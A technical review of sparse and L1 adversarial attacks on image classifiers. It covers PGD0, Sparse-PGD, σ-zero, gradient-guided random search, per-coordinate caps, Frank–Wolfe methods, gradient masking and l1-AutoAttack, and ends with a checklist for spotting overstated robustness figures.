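Long steps avoid this problem but create another. The current gradient almost entirely determines which pixels change, and it may poorly predict the effect of changing a pixel from one extreme to the other. Zhong and Liu report that PGD0 often gets stuck in local maxima, which they attribute to the non-convex set.

In its first tests, PGD0 was effective and needed little computation. By changing at most ten pixels, it reduced the accuracy of an undefended CIFAR-10 network to 7.0%, compared with 57.0% for SparseFool, an older gradient attack. CornerSearch, a slower attack from the same paper, reduced accuracy to 2.2%. CornerSearch uses no gradients and begins by trying eight extreme colours for each of the image's 1,024 pixels.

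PGD0 was much less reliable on networks trained to resist it. Zhong and Liu tested one such network with attacks limited to 20 pixels. Its robust accuracy was 56.0% under PGD0 but 2.4% under a combination of stronger attacks.

### Sparse-PGD separates the pixels from their colours

Sparse-PGD writes the perturbation as δ = m · w. The mask m contains a 1 for each pixel the attack changes and a 0 for every other pixel, and w stores a colour change for every pixel, including those outside the mask. The attack also keeps a score t_i for each pixel, and the mask selects the k highest scores. Each iteration does the following:

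1. Compute the gradient g at x + m · w.
2. Move the colour changes w by α in the direction of the gradient's sign and clip to the valid box, as in an L-infinity attack.
3. Compute h_i = S′(t_i) · (g_i·w_i) for each pixel, where S′ is the slope of the sigmoid function S, and add β h/‖h‖₂ to the scores.
4. Select the k pixels with the highest scores as the new mask.

The inner product g_i·w_i estimates how much the stored colour change of pixel i would raise the loss. A pixel outside the mask can therefore build up its score over many iterations until it enters the mask, which PGD0 does not allow. The mask can still stop changing when the leading scores are far above the rest. If it stays the same for three iterations and the attack hasn't succeeded, Sparse-PGD draws new random scores.

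The attack has two versions, which differ in step 2. One updates only the colours of pixels in the mask, so it refines the current choice. The other multiplies the gradient by the sigmoid of the scores instead of by the mask. Because the sigmoid is always positive and the step uses only signs, this moves the stored colours of all pixels. Neither version is better on every network, so Zhong and Liu combine both with Sparse-RS, a random search that uses no gradients, and call the result sparse-AutoAttack (sAA). An image counts as broken if any of the three attacks succeeds.

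On a CIFAR-10 network trained against L-infinity attacks, with a limit of 20 pixels, PGD0 left a robust accuracy of 21.4%. Sparse-RS was stronger than both versions of Sparse-PGD, leaving 8.5% against their 9.1% and 14.6%, and the combination left 6.7%. On a network trained with l1-APGD, both versions of Sparse-PGD were stronger than Sparse-RS, leaving 17.9% and 18.8% against 25.0%.

Sparse-RS had by far its largest lead on a network trained on Sparse-PGD examples. The network's accuracy was 75.9% and 75.3% under the two versions of Sparse-PGD, but only 36.2% under Sparse-RS. As with PGD0, testing the network with the attack used to train it greatly overstated its robustness.

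The separation into a mask and colours also works for shapes. If each score is for the position of a 3 × 3 patch instead of a single pixel, the same updates determine where to place a limited number of patches.

### σ-zero smooths the count

The L0 norm gives no useful gradient, because it stays constant until a coordinate becomes exactly zero and then jumps. Cinà, Villani and colleagues (2024), in *σ-zero*, replace it with a smooth function and look for the smallest number of changed coordinates instead of fixing a limit:

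minimise M(x + δ) + (1/d) Σ δ_i² / (δ_i² + σ)

M is zero if the network mislabels the image, and otherwise it is 1 plus the difference between the true class's score and the highest other score. With σ = 0.001, a change of 0.01 counts as 0.09 of a coordinate and a change of 0.1 as 0.91.

The slope of this surrogate, 2δσ/(δ² + σ)², is about a thousand times larger at a change of 0.01 than at 0.5. It therefore pushes small changes towards zero and leaves large ones almost alone, while an L1 penalty pulls on both equally. But the slope is zero when the change is exactly zero, so the surrogate does not stop the loss gradient from changing coordinates that are still unchanged. When Cinà and colleagues tested the surrogate alone, the attack perturbed every coordinate slightly.

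The attack therefore adds a threshold τ, which starts at 0.3. Each iteration divides the gradient by its largest absolute entry, takes a downhill step of size η, clips to the valid box and sets every change smaller than τ to zero. The threshold then rises by 0.01η to make the perturbation sparser if the network mislabels the image, and falls by the same amount otherwise. The step size η starts at 1 and shrinks during the run, and the attack keeps the successful perturbation with the fewest changes.

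On a robust CIFAR-10 network, the median successful perturbation from σ-zero changed 11 of the 3,072 coordinates. The L0 version of B&B, started from misclassified images, needed 16 and took over six times as long. With a limit of 24 coordinates, σ-zero succeeded on 77.1% of images, Sparse-RS on 72.5%, Sparse-PGD on 66.4% and PGD0 on 38.2%. σ-zero was the strongest of these attacks in 17 of the 18 combinations of network and limit.

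These results don't carry over to pixel limits, because σ-zero counts each colour channel separately. Changing one channel in each of 30 pixels and changing all three channels in 10 pixels both count as 30 changes, but only the first breaks a 20-pixel limit. *A Versatile Framework for Designing Group-Sparse Adversarial Attacks* (2025) also uses a smoothed count, but can apply it to coordinates, whole pixels or groups of pixels.

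### L0 attacks at the end of 2026

*Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* (2026) compares these attacks under pixel limits. It concludes that the gradient attacks are weak because PGD0 and Sparse-PGD both move to each new perturbation even if the loss gets worse.

That rule is risky because changing a whole pixel is a long step. Each of the three channels can move by up to 1, so if K bounds the curvature for that pixel, the linear prediction can be wrong by up to 3K/2. On nine public robust CIFAR-10 networks, the correlation between the predicted and true effects of adding a pixel was only 0.10 to 0.28. It was negative on two networks trained with Sparse-PGD.

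A simple model shows how much checking the loss helps. Suppose 50 of 1,024 pixels are helpful, and the attack can change at most 20 pixels but needs ten helpful ones to succeed. If the gradient carries no information and the attack accepts every move, each set of pixels it tries has at most about a one in 70 million chance of succeeding. An attack that swaps one random pixel at a time and keeps only swaps that help needs about 300 steps on average.

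The paper's attack, gradient-guided random search (GRS), uses the gradient only to suggest moves. It starts with k random pixels and repeats four operations:

1. Drop some pixels, chosen at random with a preference for those that seem to contribute least.
2. Add as many new ones, with a preference for those with the largest predicted gain.
3. Give each new pixel the extreme colour indicated by the signs of its gradient entries.
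4. Run the network and keep the swap only if the loss improves.

GRS also avoids proposing the same pixel again until it has accepted a swap. The table gives robust accuracy after 10,000 iterations of each attack. The Sparse-PGD column shows the better of that attack's two versions.

| Network | Pixels | PGD0 | σ-zero | Sparse-PGD | Sparse-RS | sAA | GRS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, trained on L-infinity | 20 | 21.4% | 23.4% | 10.0% | 9.2% | 7.6% | 5.0% |
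| CIFAR-10, trained on L2 | 20 | 15.1% | 26.9% | 5.8% | 10.9% | 4.7% | 6.4% |
| CIFAR-10, trained on Sparse-PGD | 20 | 75.7% | 78.4% | 75.0% | 35.2% | 35.2% | 34.8% |
| ImageNet, undefended | 50 | 48.2% | 5.7% | 3.7% | 5.3% | 2.6% | 3.3% |
| ImageNet, trained on L-infinity | 50 | 36.6% | 8.1% | 10.5% | 9.5% | 7.6% | 7.7% |

GRS was stronger than sAA or within one percentage point of it in 17 of the 18 main settings, and significantly stronger in eight. It used less than half as much computation as running all three attacks in sAA on every image. Making GRS accept every move raised robust accuracy by 9.1 to 29.2 points, more than any other change tested. This is strong evidence for checking the loss, because the rest of the attack stayed the same.

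The comparison is less fair to two of the older attacks. σ-zero minimised the number of changed coordinates, while the test counted changed pixels, but it still did as well as GRS on some ImageNet networks. The paper lists a single step length for PGD0, about 471, which moves a CIFAR-10 coordinate by 0.15 on average but an ImageNet coordinate by only 0.003. This may explain part of PGD0's poor results on ImageNet.

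sAA is still useful alongside GRS. On the network trained against L2 attacks, sAA succeeded on 50 images where GRS failed, and GRS succeeded on 15 where sAA failed. Running both attacks reduced robust accuracy to 3.9%, lower than either achieved alone.

### Capping each coordinate within an L1 budget

A pixel limit forces the attacker to concentrate the perturbation. Shirian and colleagues studied the opposite restriction, which keeps the L1 budget but forbids large changes to any one coordinate:

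‖δ‖₁ ≤ B, |δ_i| ≤ c for every i, and x + δ ∈ [0,1]^d

With c = 1, this is the ordinary L1 problem. Smaller caps force the attack to spread its budget across more coordinates. With B = 4, the attack must change at least 64 coordinates to use the whole budget under a cap of 16/255, and at least 510 under a cap of 2/255.

The researchers ran l1-APGD, SLIDE and the L1 version of FMN for 100 steps each, with six caps from 64/255 down to 2/255. For the capped runs, they replaced each attack's usual projection with an exact projection onto the budget, the cap and the valid box, and changed nothing else. They attacked six networks without adversarial training, two each for CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, which gave 18 combinations of network and attack. The main budgets were 4 for the CIFAR datasets and 20 for ImageNet.

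The selected cap for each combination is the tightest one that kept at least 95% of the attack's uncapped success rate. The table shows the success rate without a cap, the success rate at the selected cap, and that cap in brackets as a multiple of 1/255.

| Network | l1-APGD | SLIDE | FMN |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 96.0% → 92.7% (16) | 90.8% → 88.6% (32) | 96.0% → 92.3% (16) |
| CIFAR-10, WideResNet | 96.9% → 93.0% (8) | 89.3% → 88.1% (32) | 96.4% → 95.0% (16) |
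| CIFAR-100, ResNet-18 | 97.5% → 93.9% (8) | 93.3% → 91.8% (32) | 96.2% → 92.4% (8) |
| CIFAR-100, WideResNet | 97.4% → 98.3% (2) | 91.4% → 87.3% (8) | 92.2% → 89.9% (2) |
| ImageNet, ResNet-50 | 89.0% → 85.0% (4) | 86.3% → 83.4% (8) | 89.7% → 88.8% (8) |
| ImageNet, ViT-B/16 | 63.5% → 67.3% (4) | 71.1% → 68.3% (8) | 76.0% → 74.0% (16) |

Every selected cap was 32/255 or less. At these caps, the attacks kept a median of 97% of their uncapped success. The caps reduced the largest change by a median of 80% and nearly tripled the effective number of changed coordinates (the squared L1 norm divided by the squared L2 norm).

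The 97% partly reflects the selection rule, which excludes anything below 95%. The sizes of the caps are more informative. The median cap was 8/255, the usual L-infinity radius for CIFAR-10, but it rose to 32/255 when the researchers required the attacks to keep 99% of their success. The results for SLIDE are harder to interpret because its uncapped runs used its original projection, so they differ from the capped runs in both the cap and the projection.

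A capped attack might look more spread out only because it uses less of its budget. To rule this out, Shirian and colleagues reran the uncapped attack on each image with exactly the L1 norm that the capped attack had used. For l1-APGD on the CIFAR-10 ResNet-18, the median largest change was 0.06 with the cap and 0.31 without it, and the effective number of coordinates was 90 with the cap and 37 without it. On the ImageNet ResNet-50, the effective number was about 1,770 with the cap and 215 without it. Concentrated and spread-out perturbations of the same L1 norm can therefore both fool these networks.

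The capped perturbations also changed the ImageNet images less according to LPIPS and DISTS, two learned measures of visual difference. For l1-APGD with a cap of 4/255, LPIPS fell by 68% and DISTS by 62%. No people judged the images, so this doesn't establish that the changes were harder to see.

An attack has to enforce the per-coordinate cap during its search. On 4,750 images with a cap of 16/255, l1-APGD succeeded on 92.2% when it searched within the cap, but on only 46.7% when the researchers ran it without a cap and clipped the finished perturbation. For FMN, the rates were 91.9% and 3.8%. Clipping removes part of the perturbation without letting the attack compensate at other coordinates. FMN's success rate probably falls further because FMN looks for the smallest successful perturbation, which lies so close to the boundary between classes that even a small reduction can undo the attack.

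### Capped attacks on robust networks

Adversarially trained networks differed in how tight a cap the attacks could tolerate. On Croce and Hein's network trained against L1 attacks, l1-APGD kept 96.6% of its success with a cap of 32/255, but SLIDE needed 64/255 to keep 95%. On Maini and colleagues' network trained on all three norms, both attacks needed 64/255. On two XCiT networks trained against L-infinity attacks, one for CIFAR-10 and one for ImageNet, l1-APGD kept less than 95% of its success at all six caps. One explanation is that L-infinity training protects a network against small changes to every pixel, so an L1 attacker needs large changes to individual pixels to fool it.

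A cap of 4/255 did not weaken SLIDE on the ImageNet XCiT, which seems to contradict this, but the result may reflect SLIDE's sparsity setting more than the network. SLIDE changes 1% of the coordinates per step, which is 1,505 on ImageNet. If it spread its budget of 20 evenly over these, each would change by only 3.4/255, so the cap would hardly restrict it.

The evidence from robust networks is also more limited. Even without a cap, the attacks succeeded on fewer than 30% of the CIFAR-10 images at a budget of 4. The usual radius is 12, and the pattern could change at that budget.

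### When a smaller set gives more successes

On 800 ImageNet images, l1-APGD succeeded against ViT-B/16 on 508 (63.5%) without a per-coordinate cap and on 630 (78.75%) with a cap of 32/255. Any perturbation that respects both the l1 budget and the cap also respects the budget alone, so a perfect attack would succeed at least as often without the cap. The uncapped attack therefore missed valid adversarial examples for at least 122 images.

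The cause must be incomplete optimisation, because the cap only shrinks the set of allowed perturbations and can't make the network more vulnerable. In 100 steps, l1-APGD searched the smaller set more successfully, perhaps because the cap kept it from concentrating the budget on a few pixels before it had found the right ones.

With a cap of 4/255, l1-APGD's success on this network was 106% of its uncapped success, but only 85% of its success with a cap of 32/255. The first figure is high mainly because the uncapped attack was weak.

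Shirian and colleagues tested this explanation on another network, ResNet-50, with 700 images and a cap of 64/255. With one run, l1-APGD succeeded on 88.7% of images without the cap and 92.7% with it. With five runs, the rates were 92.4% and 94.4%, so the extra runs halved the gap from 4 points to 2. For each image, they kept the highest-loss perturbation from the five runs instead of counting a success in any run, so the true five-run rates may be slightly higher. They did not repeat the test on ViT-B/16, where the gap was much larger.

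### Frank–Wolfe attacks need no projection

The Frank–Wolfe method offers another way to stay within the limits. At each iteration, it finds the point s of the feasible set that maximises g·s, then moves part of the way towards it:

δ ← (1 − γ)δ + γs, with γ between 0 and 1

If the feasible set is convex, every point between δ and s also lies in it, so the attack never needs a projection. For an L1 limit combined with the valid box, the attack constructs s by filling the coordinates with the largest gradient entries first.

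In the earlier four-coordinate example, the attack has reached δ = (0.1, −0.3, 0.5, 0.1) and the gradient is (4, −2, 0.2, 1). The feasible point with the largest linear gain is s = (0.1, −0.3, 0, 0.6). With γ = 0.5, the attack moves halfway to s, reaching (0.1, −0.3, 0.25, 0.35), and the linear gain rises from 1.2 to 1.4. The projected step had lowered it to 0.87.

Despite this advantage, the Frank–Wolfe L1 attack in Tramèr and Boneh's test did much worse than SLIDE. They suspected the cause was its step sizes, which shrank in proportion to 1/t. With γ = 1/t, for example, the perturbation is the average of all the points s found so far, so the hundredth step moves it only a hundredth of the way to the new point. If the first few gradients point to the wrong pixels, the attack takes many steps to replace those changes.

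Boreiko, Augustin and colleagues proposed an adaptive version in 2022, called Auto-Frank-Wolfe (AFW). Duhme, Eilers and Jiang (2026), in *Exploring Sparsity and Smoothness of Arbitrary ℓp Norms in Adversarial Attacks*, describe it as based on APGD, which adjusts its step size as it runs. AFW works for every Lp norm with p above 1 and includes the valid box in the linear problem. If b_i is the room of coordinate i in the direction of its gradient entry, the best linear point is

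s_i = sign(g_i) min(b_i, (|g_i| / (pμ))^(1/(p−1)))

If the box alone doesn't keep the norm within ε, the attack chooses μ so that the norm of s is exactly ε. Finding μ takes time proportional to d log d. The formula Duhme and colleagues print lacks the exponent 1/(p−1), so it is correct only for p = 2.

When the box limits have no effect, this is the steepest step for the Lp norm. With p = 1.5 the exponent is 2, so a gradient entry twice as large gets four times the change. For the gradient (4, −2, 1, 0.5) and a radius of 1, the best point without the box is (0.91, −0.23, 0.06, 0.01). Most of the change goes to one coordinate, but none is exactly zero.

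### The balance between sparsity and smoothness

Boreiko and colleagues chose p = 1.5 to make images that explain a classifier's decisions, because the changes looked sparse and smooth. A smooth perturbation varies gradually between neighbouring pixels instead of forming isolated dots. Duhme and colleagues measured how sparsity and smoothness depend on p.

The experiments covered nine networks, five convolutional and four transformers, each with and without adversarial training. The datasets were CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, a set of flower photographs and a set of traffic signs. The values of p ran from 1 to 2 in steps of 0.05, plus 1.01. The attack was l1-APGD at p = 1 and AFW at all other values. For each p, the radius was the one at which the attack reduced accuracy to a third of its original value, so that the perturbations compared were equally strong.

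Counting zeros is of little use when p is above 1, so they used two measures of how unevenly an attack distributes its changes. The Gini index, best known from studies of income, is 0 if all changes have the same size and close to 1 if a few coordinates hold nearly everything. The Hoyer measure is

(√d − ‖δ‖₁/‖δ‖₂) / (√d − 1)

It is 1 if only one coordinate changes and 0 if all change equally. An equal change to 37 of 3,072 coordinates scores 0.91.

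They also defined three measures of smoothness. Two measure how much the perturbation changes under blurring or a filter that removes fine detail. The third measures how well the values and slopes at neighbouring pixels predict each pixel. They rescaled every measure to run from 0 to 1 for each network and dataset, then chose the p whose lowest score was highest.

The best balance was usually at p between 1.3 and 1.5. The best values for convolutional networks clustered around 1.3, while those for transformers varied more and were often between 1.4 and 1.5. Smoothness rose with p up to about 1.4 and then levelled off. Sparsity fell most steeply between 1.4 and 1.8. On one transformer, adversarial training raised the average best p from 1.3 to 1.7.

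The selection rule makes a p between 1 and 2 likely. If sparsity falls from 1 to 0 as p rises and smoothness climbs from 0 to 1, the lowest score is 0 at both ends and always peaks somewhere in between, however small the original differences were. Where the best p lies is therefore more informative than the finding that neither L1 nor L2 is best.

The smoothness measures also depend on the size of the perturbation. Halving every change halves the difference between the perturbation and its blurred version, so the score improves even though the pattern is the same. Part of the rise in smoothness may therefore come from attacks at higher p needing less total change to reach the same accuracy. Dividing each perturbation by its length before measuring it would separate the effect of size from that of pattern.

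The results at p = 1 are hard to compare with the rest because they come from a different attack. On most networks, l1-APGD changed more pixels than AFW at p = 1.01, although the two norms are almost identical. At p = 1.01 the exponent is 100, so a gradient entry half as large as the biggest gets a change 2^100 times smaller, which the computer rounds away when it adds the change to the image. l1-APGD instead starts by changing a fifth of all coordinates. On adversarially trained networks, attacks with p near 1 changed almost the whole image.

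Duhme and colleagues adjusted every radius to give the same accuracy, so their study shows how the perturbations differ in shape but not which norm gives the strongest attack. An intermediate norm is a reasonable choice for producing changes that are both concentrated and smooth. It is not a reasonable choice for measuring robustness to L1 changes, because the L1 limit defines what the attacker may do in that case.

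## Recognising an L1 robustness figure that is too high

Weak L1 attacks have made some networks look robust when they were not. Five of the 12 CIFAR-10 networks that Croce and Hein tested in 2021 already had published L1 figures. Kim, Tack and Hwang (2020) and Xu and Yang (2020) each trained one of the five against L-infinity attacks only. Madaan, Shin and Hwang (2021) trained another against L-infinity, L2 and L1 attacks together, and Maini and colleagues trained the other two, AVG and MSD, against the same three. AVG training uses all three attacks on every image. MSD training uses a single attack that computes an L-infinity, an L2 and an L1 step at every iteration and keeps the most damaging one.

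The table compares the published figures with results from one 100-step run of SLIDE and from l1-AutoAttack, a set of four attacks that Croce and Hein assembled. The L1 radius is 12.

| Network | Clean accuracy | Published L1 figure | SLIDE | l1-AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kim, Tack and Hwang | 81.9% | 81.18% | 25.1% | 15.1% |
| Xu and Yang | 83.8% | 59.63% | 18.2% | 7.6% |
| Madaan, Shin and Hwang | 82.0% | 55.0% | 56.1% | 51.9% |
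| Maini and colleagues, AVG | 84.6% | 54.0% | 53.8% | 46.8% |
| Maini and colleagues, MSD | 82.1% | 53.0% | 53.2% | 46.5% |

The two networks with the highest published figures were the least robust. Anyone choosing a defence from those figures would have concluded that L-infinity training protects against L1 changes better than training on L1 attacks does.

An existing attack could have found the two large errors. A single run of SLIDE, an attack from 2019, would have cut the first figure by 56 points and the second by 41. The errors for the networks of Maini and colleagues are harder to detect, because SLIDE gives almost exactly the published figures. B&B, another attack from 2019, lowers those figures to 49.0% and 47.7% with ten restarts, so it could have found most of the seven-point error.

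The comparison for the first network is less direct than the others. Kim, Tack and Hwang could not share their original networks for privacy reasons, so Croce and Hein trained a new one with the published code. The new network matched the original's robust accuracy under L-infinity attacks but not its clean accuracy. Retraining is still unlikely to explain a difference of 66 points.

A robustness figure can also be misread if its radius is misstated. The paper by Madaan, Shin and Hwang gives a radius of 2000/255, about 7.84, but they told Croce and Hein that the 55.0% was for a radius of 12. Under l1-AutoAttack, this network's accuracy is 60.6% at a radius of 8 and 51.9% at 12. Confusing the two radii would therefore cause a larger error (about 9 percentage points) than the weakness of the original attack did (about 3 points).

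### Networks that resist only their training attack

A weak attack does more harm in training, because the network can learn to resist only that attack. Croce and Hein trained a CIFAR-10 network against ten-step SLIDE with a radius of 12 and the usual k of 1%, which means each step changes 31 coordinates. At first the network resisted both this attack and l1-APGD with 100 steps. Around training iteration 4,000, its accuracy dropped to nearly zero under l1-APGD but stayed high under ten-step SLIDE.

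A network can overfit to the attack used in training, which researchers call catastrophic overfitting. Testing on new images does not reveal the problem, because the network resists that attack on new images too. The best-known cases under L-infinity come from training with a single sign step, but under L1 even training with ten steps did not prevent it.

Maini and colleagues had found something similar a year earlier. Their network trained only on L1 attacks was reasonably robust to L1 PGD, but its accuracy fell to 7.9% once they added gradient-free attacks. Under the same L1 tests, their L2-trained network had 46.6% accuracy, and even their L-infinity network had 16.0%.

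Croce and Hein blame the fixed number of coordinates that SLIDE changes, while Jiang and colleagues blame sparsity itself. The table shows the results of training with several attacks. The last column gives accuracy under the strongest set of L1 attacks each team ran.

| Training attack | Steps | Coordinates per step | Test radius | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SLIDE | 10 | 31 | 12 | near 0% |
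| SLIDE | 10 | 154 | 12 | about 50% |
| l1-APGD | 10 | 154 at first, then adaptive | 12 | 59.7% |
| SLIDE (Tramèr and Boneh) | 20 | random, 15 to 614 | 7.84 | 66.2% |

The second row is evidence against lack of variation being the only cause, since k was fixed there too and the network did not collapse. The L1 network of Maini and colleagues is also evidence against it. Their usual attack draws k at random between 5 and 20, so if they used it here, the steps varied but were all very sparse. Both cases fit the explanation of Jiang and colleagues better. Variation may still help, because l1-APGD, which recalculates k at every step when run for only ten steps, gave a better network than SLIDE with 154 coordinates. However, l1-APGD is also the stronger attack, and Croce and Hein give that as the reason for the difference.

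Tramèr and Boneh had seen the same overfitting with a fixed k, but they changed k and the number of steps together, so their result doesn't show which change mattered. Their figure is also hard to compare with that of Croce and Hein's l1-APGD network, because the two networks have different architectures. The l1-APGD network kept 70.6% accuracy at the slightly larger radius of 8, under stronger attacks.

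The single-step method of Jiang and colleagues, which replaces coordinate steps with Euclidean ones, also avoided the collapse on larger problems. On CIFAR-100 with a radius of 6, it reached 38.0% accuracy under AutoAttack, compared with 36.5% for the next-best fast method and 42.2% for multi-step APGD training. On a 100-class version of ImageNet with a radius of 72, it reached 46.7%, while the next-best fast method reached 45.8% and took about a third longer to train.

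Raising the training radius from 12 to 18 on CIFAR-10 improved robust accuracy and also lifted clean accuracy from 69.7% to 78.4%. A stronger training attack normally lowers clean accuracy, so the rise in both suggests that something had gone wrong in training at the ordinary radius of 12.

The problem also occurs outside L1. In *Fast Adversarial Training against Sparse Attacks Requires Loss Smoothing*, Zhong, Huang and Liu (2025) found catastrophic overfitting when they trained networks on single-step attacks that could change only a limited number of pixels. They trace it to the attack choosing poor locations for its changes, and report that the training loss is more jagged under this limit than under L1, L2 or L-infinity.

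### Gradients that mislead in a different norm

Gradient masking means that a network's gradients are uninformative, so gradient attacks fail even though adversarial images exist. A network can have masked gradients under L1 attacks even if it was never trained on them. Tramèr and Boneh found this on MNIST, where they tested each network with SLIDE, EAD (an elastic-net attack) and the Pointwise Attack. The Pointwise Attack uses only the predicted label. It starts from a noisy, misclassified image and restores coordinates to their clean values as long as the label stays wrong. The table gives accuracy at an L1 radius of 10.

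| Network trained on | SLIDE | Pointwise Attack | All three attacks combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean images only | 13.0% | 72.1% | 12.4% |
| L1 | 78.6% | 91.6% | 78.5% |
| L-infinity | 66.9% | 15.0% | 12.1% |
| All three norms | 72.1% | 69.6% | 62.6% |

The Pointwise Attack is normally much weaker than SLIDE, as the first two rows show, but it is stronger on the L-infinity network. A researcher who ran only SLIDE would have reported 66.9% accuracy, although the network is no more robust to L1 changes than an undefended one. The same network's accuracy under L2 attacks was 78.1% with PGD and 14.0% with the Boundary Attack, which, like the Pointwise Attack, uses no gradients.

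The cause lies in the network's first layer. Almost all of its filters have very small weights, but three have a single large weight and act as thresholds on one pixel. In one well-known network of this kind, by Mądry and colleagues, one filter computes approximately

1.34 × max(x_i − 0.3, 0)

and another switches on at 0.7 instead of 0.3. Most MNIST pixels are exactly 0 or 1. An L-infinity attack with a radius of 0.3 can raise a black pixel only to 0.3 and lower a white one only to 0.7, so it never switches a filter on or off. The loss is then smooth, if rather flat, and PGD works well.

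An L1 attack can move a pixel past the threshold, but it can't tell from the gradient that this would help. A threshold filter outputs 0 at every brightness up to 0.3, so its slope is zero at a black pixel, even though turning that pixel white would raise the output to 0.94. The gradient there comes only from the small-weight filters, which are a poor guide to which pixels to choose. An attack that spreads its budget can raise 33 black pixels to 0.3 without activating any threshold filter, although the same budget could turn ten of them white.

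Tramèr and Boneh plotted the loss around two test images and found sharp steps. The gradient-free attacks had succeeded in directions at right angles to those PGD explored. An earlier explanation was that the network's gradients were very small, but that would not explain why gradient attacks work well on the same network under L-infinity.

Networks trained on all three norms also learned threshold filters, and Maini and colleagues found that MNIST networks with more of these filters tended to be more vulnerable to gradient-free attacks. When they searched over training settings, nearly every network kept more than 50% accuracy under gradient attacks in all three norms. After they added the gradient-free Pointwise Attack, only 10% of the settings for one method produced a network above 40%. With gradient attacks alone, the search could hardly have distinguished the robust networks from the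 vulnerable ones.

This form of masking depends on the data. CIFAR-10 pixels take many intermediate values, so a threshold separates them less cleanly from their perturbed versions. On Tramèr and Boneh's L-infinity network for CIFAR-10, accuracy was 19.4% under SLIDE and 52.7% under the Pointwise Attack, so the gradient-based attack was the stronger of the two, as is normal.

### l1-AutoAttack and its gradient-free part

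Croce and Hein designed l1-AutoAttack to test any classifier with the same settings. It counts an image as broken if any of four attacks succeeds:

- l1-APGD with the cross-entropy loss, five runs of 100 iterations.
- l1-APGD with a targeted loss, again five runs of 100 iterations. This loss compares the true class's score with that of a chosen wrong class and divides the gap by the spread of the scores, so multiplying every score by ten doesn't change it.
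- FAB, aimed at each of the nine most likely wrong classes.
- l1-Square Attack, which makes 5,000 queries to the network and uses no gradients.

The L1 version of Square Attack has to find budget for each new patch, and it takes it from another part of the image. One iteration works as follows:

1. Pick two square windows of equal size at random.
2. In each colour channel, add up the sizes of the current changes in both windows, plus a third of any budget still unspent.
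3. Erase the changes in the second window and put the whole sum into the first, as a mix of the changes already there and a fixed pattern with a random sign.
4. Multiply the whole perturbation by three and project it exactly onto the feasible set.
5. Keep the result if it narrows the gap between the true class's score and the highest other score.

The windows shrink as the attack proceeds. Tripling makes the perturbation sparser because the projection then has to subtract more from every coordinate. For example, if the radius is 0.6 and we ignore the box, projecting the changes (0.3, 0.2, 0.1) directly leaves them unchanged, because they sum to 0.6. Tripling them first gives (0.9, 0.6, 0.3), which the projection reduces to (0.45, 0.15, 0).

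The next table gives robust accuracy under each part for the five networks used earlier to compare step rules.

| Network trained on | l1-APGD, cross-entropy | l1-APGD, targeted | FAB | Square | All four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | 60.8% | 60.8% | 65.9% | 71.8% | 60.3% |
| All three norms | 48.6% | 47.4% | 53.5% | 63.5% | 46.5% |
| L2 | 25.5% | 26.3% | 30.3% | 50.3% | 24.0% |
| L-infinity | 6.1% | 6.7% | 13.0% | 28.0% | 4.9% |
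| Masked | 32.2% | 33.4% | 78.6% | 20.2% | 16.9% |

On 11 of the 12 networks, adding FAB and Square to the two l1-APGD attacks lowers robust accuracy by at most 0.3 points. On the twelfth, which has masked gradients, it lowers robust accuracy from 27.2% to 16.9%. Square therefore adds almost nothing in ordinary cases but is essential when gradients are misleading.

Croce and Hein compared l1-AutoAttack with the combined result of five other attacks (EAD, ALMA, SLIDE, B&B and the Pointwise Attack) to see how much it misses. The five attacks had more than twice the computing budget. l1-AutoAttack gave a lower robustness figure on seven networks, the same figure on one, and a figure at most 0.7 points higher on the other four.

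### Checks in order of effort

A researcher who doubts an L1 figure can start with checks that take minutes, then move to those that need new attacks. In every check, an image counts as broken if any valid run breaks it. On one of Tramèr and Boneh's MNIST networks, accuracy was 66.3%, 62.4% and 68.6% under three separate L1 attacks, but 53.9% when the attacks were combined in this way.

1. Compare the figure with clean accuracy and confirm the radius. At a radius of 12 on CIFAR-10, an L1 figure within a few points of clean accuracy almost certainly means that the attack failed. The 81.18% in the first table is an example.

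2. Measure how much of the budget the attack spent on the images it failed to break, by dividing ‖δ‖₁ by ε. If the gradient is nonzero in a coordinate with room to move, spending more would raise the linear approximation, so most of these values should be close to 1. Low values point to steps that are too few or too short, to the loop in which clipping cancels every step, or to the two-stage projection. Values of exactly zero suggest a gradient of zero or a loop from the first iteration. The check doesn't apply to attacks that look for the smallest successful change.

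3. Replace the two-stage projection with the exact one and change nothing else. If accuracy falls, the old figure was too high. If it stays the same, the projection was not the main problem, but the step rule may still be poor, as it is in SLIDE.

4. Vary k, for instance over 0.3%, 1% and 3% of the coordinates. In Croce and Hein's tests, accuracy on all 11 ordinary networks first fell and then rose as k grew, so the lowest point shows roughly the right setting. On the masked network it rose from the smallest k onwards. That pattern is a reason to suspect the gradients, although one network is thin evidence for a general rule.

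5. Add steps, restarts and a second loss. Ten restarts of SLIDE lowered accuracy by 1.5 points on the MSD network, from 53.2% to 51.7%, but by 10.8 points on the masked one. A large drop means that the first run had not converged and that further runs will probably find more. A small drop shows only that this attack has little left to find. SLIDE had nearly levelled off on the MSD network, five points above l1-AutoAttack. Maini and colleagues recommend ten restarts for every attack, and especially for gradient-free ones.

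6. Run a gradient-free attack. On the 11 ordinary networks, l1-Square Attack left accuracy 8 to 23 points higher than one run of l1-APGD did. If it comes out lower, the gradients are misleading, and true robust accuracy is probably below both figures. If it comes out higher, this is reassuring but not proof, because a random search can also miss adversarial images.

7. Attack a smaller feasible set. A higher success rate there proves that the original attack missed valid examples, as in the tests of a per-coordinate cap by Shirian and colleagues. The L2 ball offers another smaller set. On CIFAR-10, every perturbation with an L2 length of at most 0.21 has an L1 norm below 12, because the L1 norm is at most 55.4 times the L2 length. The L1 figure therefore can't be higher than the accuracy under an ordinary L2 attack at that radius.

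The order of the checks matters because a failure in an early check distorts the results of later ones. If an attack uses only a quarter of its budget, changing k will affect it in unexpected ways, and extra restarts will mostly repeat the same mistake. Even when an evaluation passes all seven checks, its figure is only an upper bound on robust accuracy.

### L1 testing in 2026

l1-AutoAttack at a radius of 12 has become the usual test for CIFAR-10. Jiang and colleagues used it in 2023, and *S2O* (2026), which adds a penalty based on the statistics of a network's weights to an existing multi-norm training method, uses it too. The paper varies the L-infinity and L2 radii between two settings but keeps 12 for L1 in both. Newer combinations of attacks, such as those of Scionis and colleagues, have so far improved on l1-AutoAttack only slightly.

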